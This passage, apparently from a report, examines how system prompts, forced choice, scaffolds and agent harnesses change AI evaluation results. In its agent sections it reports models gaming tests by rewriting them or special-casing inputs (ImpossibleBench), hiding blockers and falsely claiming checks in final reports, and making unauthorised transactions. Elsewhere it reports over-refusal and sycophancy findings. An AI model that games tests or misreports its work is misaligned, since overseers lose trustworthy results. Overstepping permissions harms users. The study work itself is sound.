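The researchers also used an algorithm to search among about 3.7 million combinations of day, month and year, including impossible ones such as 31 February, for the dates that most changed a model's output. These results come from a stress test and would not arise in a normal evaluation.

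Llama-3.1-8B lost 36.5 points on MMLU when given a date in the year 3846 and 28.1 points on GSM8K when given one in 1342. Llama-3.2-3B lost about 20 points on MMLU and IFEval with dates in 1941 and 1963. The other four models had no statistically significant losses, and every date that caused significant losses was outside 2024 to 2026.

The Llama models lost points mostly by refusing. Their template gives a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 with the current date directly below, and the models often pointed out the contradiction between the two instead of answering. An absurd year alone was not enough to cause large losses. With the day fixed at 14 July, no year from 1 to 9999 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by more than 5.2 points on either MMLU or GSM8K.

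Real dates can also produce poor scores if someone selects them. On IFEval, gpt-oss-20B scored from 49.0% to 72.9% across a set of dates from 2024 to 2026 that included the ones with the greatest influence on each model. Its usual score was 61.5%, so some of the selected dates raised its score and others lowered it. Part of the variation came from replies that never reached a final answer.

### One model through two routes

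How a tester accesses a model can also change the system prompt. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave models 18 dilemmas in Korean, each with two defensible options, and required a single letter in reply. They posed each dilemma 40 times, for 720 draws per model.

Claude Opus 4.8 declined to choose in 74 of the 720 draws (10.3%) made through the raw developer interface, but never declined through the command-line program that Anthropic supplies to subscribers. When it declined, it replied that one letter would distort a judgement that depends on the situation, or that the decision was not its to make.

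The two routes could differ in many ways, so Won and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, using the raw interface throughout and changing only the system prompt. Opus declined 85 times out of 720 with no system prompt and never with a generic prompt like those developers write for agents. The prompt was enough to remove Opus's refusals, but it may not have the same effect on other models, because the three other Anthropic models in the study never declined under either route.

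In this case the product was less cautious than the bare model, contrary to the common assumption. A tester who used only the raw interface would have reported reluctance that the program's users never saw. The model objects to the question when nothing discourages it from objecting, which a tester who used only the program would have missed.

The choices themselves also changed with the route. The table compares each company's client program with the raw interface.

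| Model | Average change in how often it chose an option | Dilemmas on which its preferred option changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.9 points | 4 of 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25.8 points | 3 of 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.4 points | 2 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.8 points | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.1 points | 1 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 points | 0 of 18 |

With only 40 draws per dilemma, sampling noise alone could produce a shift as small as GPT-5.4's, but not shifts as large as those of the Anthropic models. The access route can also affect OpenAI's models, since GPT-5.5 shifted by about 25 points when the researchers used a third client.

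Much of the change for Opus came from the option bias described earlier. Through the subscription program, Opus mostly gave the same letter on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, regardless of which option that letter stood for. It did this less often through the raw interface. The generic agent prompt did not reproduce the program's pattern of choices. Won and colleagues therefore show that a system prompt changes the answers, but they cannot tell which part of Anthropic's program produced the shift in the table.

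### A model tuned to its own prompt

Fine-tuning can tie a model closely to the prompt it will receive in use. *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) describes a tool built at PayPal that simulates how people will react to a planned product or policy change, then recommends an action: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. The researchers scored its recommendations on real cases with known outcomes.

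A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B scored 0% on 11 cases when given a generic instruction to give a verdict, and 73% (eight of 11) when given the prompt used in deployment. The model and the scoring code were the same in both runs.

The generic prompt led models to produce unofficial labels such as "delay_release" and "rollback", but the scorer accepted only the five official ones. A human reader might have given credit for "delay_release" where the answer was "delay". The test measured whether the model used the required labels, which fine-tuning had trained it to produce with the deployed prompt. The zero therefore doesn't mean that the model had no judgement without that prompt.

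Eleven cases also give only a rough estimate. A 95% interval around eight out of 11 is about 43% to 90%. On the full set of 50 cases, the same model scored 62% with its deployed prompt.

A deployed prompt can give an advantage to the model that was trained on it. Khedar and colleagues showed this by adding text that defined the five actions and discouraged hedging.

| Model | Deployed prompt | With definitions added |
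|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B | 62% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% |

The fine-tuned model scored significantly higher than all three commercial models with the deployed prompt. The researchers found no significant difference once the definitions were added, though a test of only 50 cases could easily miss one. Opus 4.8 had also helped to decide the correct labels, which may have raised its scores.

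PayPal's engineers could use the first column to predict what would happen if they swapped models and left the prompt alone. The second column is a fairer comparison of the models' judgement, although even there the block changed two things at once. Both columns cover only the tool's report-writing stage. When the researchers ran all five stages together, accuracy fell to or below the 20% expected from chance.

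### The dispute over voting information

Access routes became a public issue before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on a study of seven AI products for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions are closer to real queries than most benchmark items are.

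In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten.

The US broadcaster NPR covered the study in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through a developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers from that interface with those from the web and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

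Anthropic's objection describes a real difference, since its own documentation confirms that the apps' system prompt does not apply to the developer interface, but the missing instructions may not have caused the errors. A product prompt might reduce mistakes about deadlines by sending users to an official source, but that can't be assumed. IFPG's comparison addresses the point directly, but it was internal, and "comparable" could cover a sizeable difference. The one-in-three figure is therefore good evidence about Claude through the developer interface and weaker evidence about the Claude app. If IFPG reached other products through their public pages, its ranking also mixes differences between models with differences between access routes.

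The same argument arose in 2024, when election officials and other experts tested five models. Fortune (2024) reported that four of the five wrongly said Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before an election, and that Meta dismissed the findings as meaningless because the test did not mirror a chatbot user's typical experience. The testers had used developer interfaces. They acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these do not always give the same answers as the web chatbots, but pointed out that other companies build their services on them. Both sides had a point, because an error that chatbot users never see can still reach the customers of a company using the interface.

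NPR also ran its own test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. NPR then told them that the user was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts four supplied lists of candidates. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to draw a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

Such requests seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations in its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and that in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. The low rate is little evidence of how well the product answers those users. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve those answers. Anyone who repeated the test through the developer interface would not see the effect of that change.

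## Bias, sycophancy and opinions under forced choice

Many tests of bias, sycophancy and political opinion also use lettered options. In a bias test, the model may be asked which of two people stole a bag, based on a passage that doesn't identify the thief. In a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user thinks, the model may be given a description of the user's politics and then asked for its view on a tax. The model can't reply that the passage gives no answer, or set out both sides of the tax question, unless one of the options allows it.

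### The same safety items with and without options

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras gave five models 220 items, each with and without answer options. Each model answered both versions through a single call and through a simple scaffold (code that wraps a model in several calls). The scaffold put the whole question to the model three times and merged the answers. It barely changed the scores, so the table combines both routes, for 4,400 records in all.

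| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Free text | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting the user's view) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| BBQ (avoiding social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI systems | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

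Removing the options lowered the MMLU score, as expected given that recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it, but raised all three safety scores. Part of the MMLU gap came from three questions whose wording referred to the missing options. Excluding those questions shrank the gap in the single-call runs from 8.8 to 6.0 points. The ten questions about AI systems are too few to show whether format matters for that topic.

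The sycophancy gap varied widely between models.

| Model | Multiple choice | Free text | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |

GPT-5.2 looks least sycophantic with lettered answer options and Opus 4.6 looks least sycophantic without them, so a buyer comparing the two would choose differently depending on the format. Gringras suggests that the lettered version shows the model the agreeable answer, while in free text the model would have to write it, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

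On BBQ, only about a fifth of the gap between lettered and free-text scores comes from ambiguous passages, where free text lets a model say that the passage doesn't give the answer. On the 28 items where the passage does give the answer, models scored 91.1% with options and 99.3% without. In a separate run on 300 BBQ items, models chose "unknown" on 9.4% of the questions that had a clear answer. Many of the lost marks in the lettered version may therefore reflect excessive caution rather than prejudice.

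### How much the grading could explain

The two formats also had different graders. A program read the letter from each multiple-choice reply, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the free text using a separate rubric for each test. A lenient judge would raise the free-text scores even if the models behaved no better. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to the whole procedure and does not claim that format changes how safe a model is.

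The sycophancy gap could remain even if the judge was quite lenient. The gap is about 137 of 700 free-text replies. If the models were as sycophantic in free text as they were with options, the judge must have missed about 30% of the sycophantic free-text replies.

The BBQ gap is more fragile because it is only 29 replies out of 600. An audit of 30 free-text replies found none that the judge had wrongly passed, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of 10%, twice the size of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, did the audit, and no human regraded the replies.

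A small follow-up suggests that pressure to choose affects models' answers even without lettered options. Gringras gave GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 ten BBQ items and told them to name a person. GPT-5.2 passed eight and DeepSeek four, although both had passed all ten in ordinary free text. Gringras had selected the items because of their earlier multiple-choice results, so these pass rates don't represent BBQ as a whole.

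### Answer options lost inside a scaffold

The format experiment followed a larger one with 60,112 scored replies from six models. The larger experiment used longer versions of the three safety tests and a fourth that checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones. The models answered through a single call and through three scaffolds. One scaffold was a loop with simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. Each of these lowered the pooled pass rate by 0.8 points. The third, called map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%, which is about one extra failure in every 14 items.

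In map-reduce, the model first splits the question into smaller ones. Separate calls, known as workers, then answer these, each seeing only its own sub-question. A final call receives the original question, its options and the workers' answers, and picks a letter.

The options usually disappeared in the first step. In a sample Gringras searched, they appeared in 75 of the 150 prompts sent for splitting but only 8 of the 423 worker prompts. To see how much this mattered, Gringras added the options to every worker prompt, with a note to consider them, and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items on five models.

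| Model | Passed, single call | Passed, map-reduce | Passed, options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |
| All five | 854 | 681 | 784 | 60% |

The missing options probably caused more than half of the loss on these two tests, though the added note may have helped too. The figures for single models are rough, with a 95% interval of 4% to 67% for GPT-5.2. A smaller comparison supports the same explanation. On 50 BBQ items, DeepSeek lost 28 points under Gringras's scaffold but only 4 under a map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a common software framework. That chain also showed workers the original question.

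Removing the options raised the BBQ score in the format experiment, but losing them under map-reduce lowered it, and DeepSeek's rate of biased choices on ambiguous passages rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. One explanation that fits both results is that the final call in map-reduce still has to pick a letter, using notes from workers who never saw that "unknown" was an option, while the free-text format never requires a letter. Neither experiment isolates this explanation.

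The 7.3-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much less safe a deployed map-reduce product would be. The product would seldom receive lettered options, but it could lose other context in the same way, such as a condition stated at the start of a long request.

On the sycophancy items, the average over all the models tested moved by only 0.4 points between a single call and map-reduce, but individual models changed much more. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's view 49.0% of the time with a single call and 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama 4 went from 11.0% to 29.8%. One possible reason is that some models copied the user's politics or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus did this on 50.4% of items and Llama 4 on 25.8%. Replies were sycophantic 74.6% of the time when this happened and 60.3% otherwise. This is only a correlation, and Gringras looked for it after seeing the results.

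The scaffold with a critic included instructions for the critic to look for bias, among other faults. This scaffold raised accuracy on ambiguous BBQ passages from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that gave the answer.

Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, which could have favoured that model in small ways. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points, so the main result doesn't depend on Opus.

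### Findings that depended on the scoring rule

An earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* detected refusals by searching for keywords. Gringras later rescored the same replies with a judge model, as the study plan had specified. The two methods agreed poorly (0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and four of five exploratory findings changed.

| Finding | Keywords | Judge model |
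|---|---|---|
| Change in over-refusal under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Sub-calls that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Patterns in where a scaffold refuses | Three distinct types | Distinct only on clear-cut requests |

Only the first finding held up. The code for testing commercial agent frameworks also left out BBQ's answer options by mistake, so no model ever chose "unknown", and the frameworks appeared to have made every model severely biased. Gringras found the error only by reading the prompts the models had received.

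### Political questions with and without pressure

Unlike the questions in bias tests such as BBQ, questions about political opinion have no right answer, so a forced choice can create the opinion it is meant to measure. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration of this. It used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz in which people rate 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that had given the quiz to language models, ten used prompts meant to make the model pick an answer.

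Röttger and colleagues first showed ten models the propositions and options without that pressure. Four models, including both versions of GPT-4, never gave a valid answer, and one version of GPT-3.5 gave only one. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave no valid answer about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies and found that the model stressed it could not express an opinion in 95, argued both sides in 63, and plainly refused in only six.

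They then added pressure in four steps:

- an order to answer only with the label
- a statement that the model had to pick an option
- a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job
- a further warning that the user's grandmother would die

GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers, while GPT-3.5 gave them at least 80.6% of the time. Llama 2 complied with plain orders but stopped when threats were added. A study that forces answers and drops invalid responses would therefore describe some models well and others hardly at all.

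The forced answers also depended on wording. When the researchers replaced "What is your opinion" with close paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. Each model's position on the quiz's map moved further than the distance between the quiz makers' 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

Finally, they removed the answer options and asked the models to write something, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the proposition. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Most of the switches that affected a political scale made the answer more right-wing or more libertarian.

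That result is weaker evidence of hidden political views than it looks. Every switch went from agreement to disagreement. A general habit of agreeing when given options, or of disagreeing when writing an essay, would produce the same pattern, and its political direction would depend on the wording of the quiz's propositions. The writing prompts also required a clear stance, so this part of the study compares two kinds of forced answer and doesn't show what a model would write if a user let it stay neutral.

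All of these models are old, and Röttger and colleagues expected later ones to be more stable. They advised making claims only about a specific setting, such as how a model writes opinion pieces, rather than about a model's politics in general.

### What a forced questionnaire cannot record

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) raises the same objection. It argues that forced-choice questionnaires leave no room for a balanced answer, so the left-wing lean that many studies have reported may come from the format. When the model under study could complete a sentence freely, it tended to list several perspectives. But a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, placed nearly all of the model's responses slightly on the Republican side. Measured political leaning can therefore differ depending on whether researchers use a questionnaire, sentence completion or a probe.

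*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) adds that a questionnaire can't reveal refusal, so a model that would tell a real user it holds no opinions still appears to have them. The paper recommends longer conversations in which a simulated user argues with the model.

Repeating a question until the model answers has a similar effect. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) resubmitted refused or unreadable replies up to five times and excluded a prompt from its analysis of political stance only if all six attempts failed. A model that refused at random half the time would fail all six attempts on fewer than 2% of prompts, so almost every prompt would still have a stance score. The paper reports first-attempt refusals in an appendix, and readers need that figure as well as the stance scores to know what users see.

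Testers can also measure how a model handles political requests without asking for its opinions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports even-handedness, how often a model declines to help, and how often it adds unrequested caveats or counterarguments when the user asks for one side.

| Model | Even-handedness | Refused | Added opposing views |
|---|---|---|---|
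| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 27% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 30% |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on even-handedness, but Gemini refused eight times as often. A test that required an answer would not have shown this difference in refusals.

### The case for forcing a choice

Some researchers force a choice to expose leanings that a cautious reply would hide. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, rewrote existing bias tests in two ways. In the isolated version, the model answers a yes-or-no question about one group at a time, such as whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher. In the comparative version, it must choose between Mary and James. Neither version contains enough information to justify a preference.

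They measured bias with the parity gap:

parity gap = average of P(favours target 1) − P(favours target 2)

In the comparative version, the two probabilities add to one, so a gap of 0 means an even split and a gap of 0.77 means the model chooses the same group about 88% of the time. The table gives the size of the gap for gender, ignoring its direction.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B, isolated | Llama 3.1 70B, comparative | gpt-oss-120b, isolated | gpt-oss-120b, comparative |
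|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet (stereotypes) | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| RedditBias (stereotypes) | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous passages | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Who should get an advantage | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Who made a toxic remark | 0.22 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Comparison usually produced a much larger gap. Models tended to give advantages to women and attribute toxic remarks to men, so the preferences did not all favour the traditionally advantaged group. When the prompt contained enough information to settle the question, the two versions no longer differed significantly.

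Marcuzzi and colleagues also tested whether adding a neutral option would remove the problem. It reduced the number of definite choices, but the remaining ones were still heavily skewed. Models also chose unevenly when the researchers told them to choose at random, or when their output described the choice as random. The researchers conclude that a high rate of neutral answers is poor evidence that a model is unbiased.

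A large parity gap in the comparative version, however, shows a consistent preference but not necessarily a strong one. A model that answers yes to both Mary and James scores 0 in the isolated version, but if it consistently applies even a very slight preference for Mary, it scores the maximum in the comparative version. Consistency matters for software that ranks job applicants, because a slight but constant preference would decide every close case. For a chatbot that discusses one applicant at a time, the isolated result is the better guide.

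*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) provides further support. It gave 13 models conflicting facts attributed to different kinds of source. When it added the option "Can't be answered", 11 of the models still ranked the sources in the same order, so the pressure to choose evidently did not create those rankings.

A forced choice can also simulate a user who insists on an answer. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, wrote 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action, and asked ten people which was better. In one request, the user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their work schedule or savings. All ten people preferred to wait, while Grok 4 recommended booking at once.

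The 25 models in the study answered in free text, but the prompt limited them to two sentences and required them to recommend only one of the two actions. Without that requirement, most models often said that either option was possible. Even with it, in 4% of replies the judge model could not tell which action the model had recommended.

On dilemmas that split people evenly, a model required to choose gave the same recommendation in over 90% of its repeated answers on average. Taubenfeld and colleagues warn that such uniform advice could push millions of users in one direction. That concern applies most directly to users who press for a verdict, because others would often have received a reply that presented both options. The people in the study were allowed to give a neutral answer, but did so only 7% of the time.

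### Stated values and actual choices

Taubenfeld and colleagues also asked the models to rate themselves on the questionnaire statements that the dilemmas were based on. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The comparison used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, so the models weren't simply following an obvious social norm. A model's answers to a questionnaire about its character are thus a poor guide to the advice it will give.

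How closely a model's choices match its stated values depends partly on where the tester allows a neutral answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs, and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set those values against each other. The researchers ranked the values from each set of answers and compared the rankings with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

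| Comparing values | Choosing actions | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models could answer "depends" or "equal preference", they did so in at least 48% of the value comparisons, and at least one model did so in all of them. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, which helped at first because it removed comparisons on which the model had no clear preference. But when models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, some gave so few definite answers that little data remained for the rankings.

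The near-zero figures may mean that many models have no fixed order of values, and they don't show that models act against their stated values. A researcher could report strong agreement or none from the same models, depending on which questions allowed a neutral reply.

### No agreed direction

If forced choice always exaggerated opinions, researchers could correct for it, but the evidence doesn't point one way. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, reviewed earlier studies and call the direction of the effect disputed:

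- Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that survey answers drifted towards random choice after they corrected for the order and labels of the options.
- Kabir and colleagues found that cultural leanings became stronger when models could answer freely.
- Moore and colleagues found that models were fairly consistent across multiple-choice and open-ended questions.
- The makers of CDEval, a test of cultural values, checked six free-text answers from GPT-4 and found five of them balanced.

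The studies used different questions, models and scoring methods, so they don't directly contradict one another. Didenko and colleagues also cite STONIC, a study that ranked models' values using their questionnaire answers and, separately, their free-text responses to situations. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a median correlation of 0.04 across 14 models.

Didenko and colleagues still used forced choice for their own test of cultural values, which asks models to pick between two reasonable actions in each of 224 situations. They argue that a model's rank among other models is more trustworthy than its score. Across 20 models, scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale when they changed the topic or the role the model played, but the ranking stayed broadly the same. The ranking was also stable when they changed the language or the sampling temperature for 11 of the models.

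None of those changes removed the forced choice, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the models would rank the same way in free text. The order of the options could also have helped keep the ranking stable. The researchers showed the two actions in a fixed order, and the action that earned a point came second in 129 of the 141 items where they could identify it. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore score high in every role, topic and language. They report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but they did not keep its sample size or results.

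## Harness instructions in agent tests

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser or a command line, and reading the results. Agent tests seldom use lettered options, but the harness can still leave the model no permitted way to decline, ask a question or stop. The scaffold that dropped answer options changed the information the model had about its task, but other agent conventions change which actions are available to it when a task goes wrong.

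Suppose a user asks an agent to total last year's sales from a spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet isn't in the folder. In a product, the agent can point this out and the user can attach the file. A test may differ in four ways:

- Nobody is there to answer a question.
- If the model stops to ask one, the harness sends an automatic reply, such as "please continue".
- The run ends only when the model submits an answer or runs out of turns.
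- The scoring code compares the submission with the expected total, so reporting the missing file earns nothing.

Testers use these conventions because they run thousands of tasks unattended, and an automatic reply keeps a run from stalling when the model pauses for a confirmation it doesn't need. But together the conventions push the model to produce an answer, much as "only output an integer" does, and with an agent this can lead to unwanted actions as well as false statements. The model can invent a total, keep reporting the problem until its turns run out, or look for the figures somewhere the user never gave it permission to search.

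### Coding tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured what coding agents do when no honest submission can pass. Its tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source projects. Each task has a written specification and automatic tests, which Claude Sonnet 4 altered to contradict the specification. The "one-off" version of a task changes a single expected value. In one problem, for example, the correct count of certain integers is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different result from the same input.

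The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions put the specification first and forbade changes to the tests. Because the tests conflicted with the specification, an agent could pass only by violating these instructions, so the researchers call the pass rate the cheating rate. Some agents rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the expected value, or that counted its own calls and gave a different answer the second time.

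GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The table shows how varying the harness affected results on the conflicting versions.

| Change to the harness | Benchmark | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
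| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| A way to end the run | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A way to end the run | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions instead of one | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The loosest prompt told the model to follow the specification, "pass all tests" and leave the tests unchanged. The strict one told it to examine the tests critically and, if any contradicted the specification, to "STOP, identify them and explain why they are incorrect". Scores on the ordinary LiveCodeBench tasks did not differ significantly between the prompts. Two testers using different prompts could therefore agree on GPT-5's programming ability while one reported that it nearly always cheats and the other that it almost never does. The LiveCodeBench set has only 103 tasks, so the 1% cheating rate under the strict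 prompt represents a single task.

On SWE-bench, the strict wording helped much less. The prompt included an instruction to stop, but the harness gave the model no way to do so. The harness returned the failed tests and accepted further submissions, up to ten in all. The researchers then told the models to submit the text "flag_for_human_intervention" if they found an error in the task, and the harness ended the run when a model did so. For GPT-5, adding this option cut cheating by 45 points, compared with 12 for the strict wording. Part of the drop may have occurred because ending a run early leaves no later turns in which to cheat.

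The exit had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so it does not solve the problem for every model. Like an "Unknown" option, it also slightly lowered scores on the ordinary tasks, presumably because models sometimes gave up on solvable ones.

Allowing several submissions raised the average score on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the impossible tasks by five points. A tester interested in capability would keep the retries, and would not see the extra cheating if the benchmark contained only solvable tasks.

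Zhong and colleagues found a similar effect on SWE-bench, where a scaffold with more tools raised both legitimate scores and cheating. They suspect that models are more likely to cheat with such tools because developers mostly train them that way, but they did not test this.

The harness can also greatly affect measured capability. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize, which built the benchmark, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its own harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's.

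"Cheating" may be too strong a word for some of these runs, because in ordinary software work a test that conflicts with a written description is sometimes the more up-to-date of the two. Claude Opus 4.1 defended one solution as preserving backward compatibility, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. The models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The comparisons within each model are stronger evidence that the harness affects the result.

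### Obstacles missing from the final report

An agent that can't finish a task may submit partial work without explaining what went wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, failing to mention obstacles such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". According to highlights from the card in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

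The size of the increase is harder to establish. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) quotes a headline from The New Stack, a technology publication, that Astra is "twice as likely to hide coding failures". The headline does not name the comparison model or give either rate. A doubling could be a rise from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%, so the headline doesn't show how often a user would encounter a hidden failure.

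OpenAI also reported that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. They should therefore be less common in Codex than in the tests. A company that builds its own agent on the developer interface might have to write similar instructions to get the same benefit.

OpenAI had drawn a similar distinction in September, in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. It ran the card's deception tests without the standard developer prompt that all its products include to discourage deception. One test gave the model a task that needed a web search, made the search tool unavailable and checked whether the final message admitted this. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks chosen to draw out false reports, such as claims that the model had checked work when it had not, Sol's rate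 was about four times Astra's.

These ratios compare the models without the product's instructions, and those instructions could reduce one model's failures more than the other's. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5.2's deception rate on impossible coding tasks, if OpenAI ran that test without the instructions.

### Instructions to ask before acting

OpenAI published results for one set of agent tests both with and without the product's instructions. Models worked in realistic workplace software, including email, web browsing and sales tools. OpenAI designed the tasks to be easy to get wrong, with ambiguous requests, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. In the run with instructions, the model also received the confirmation policy that users' agents get by default, which lists actions that need the user's approval, such as making purchases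 and sending certain messages.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Some category rates exceed the overall rate, probably because each covers only the tasks in which that outcome was possible.

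Testing without the policy would have more than doubled Sol's measured overall rate of unwanted outcomes but barely changed Astra's. Sol produced unwanted outcomes 5.5 times as often as Astra without the policy and 2.7 times as often with it. For unauthorised transactions, the ratio fell from 5.6 to 1.7. Astra was still safer with the policy, but people using the default product gained less from the new model than a test without the policy would suggest.

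The policy did not help everywhere. Astra's data leak rate rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, a difference that could easily be noise. These rates are not estimates of how often agents misbehave at work, because OpenAI wrote the tasks to provoke mistakes.

### Asking permission when nobody is there

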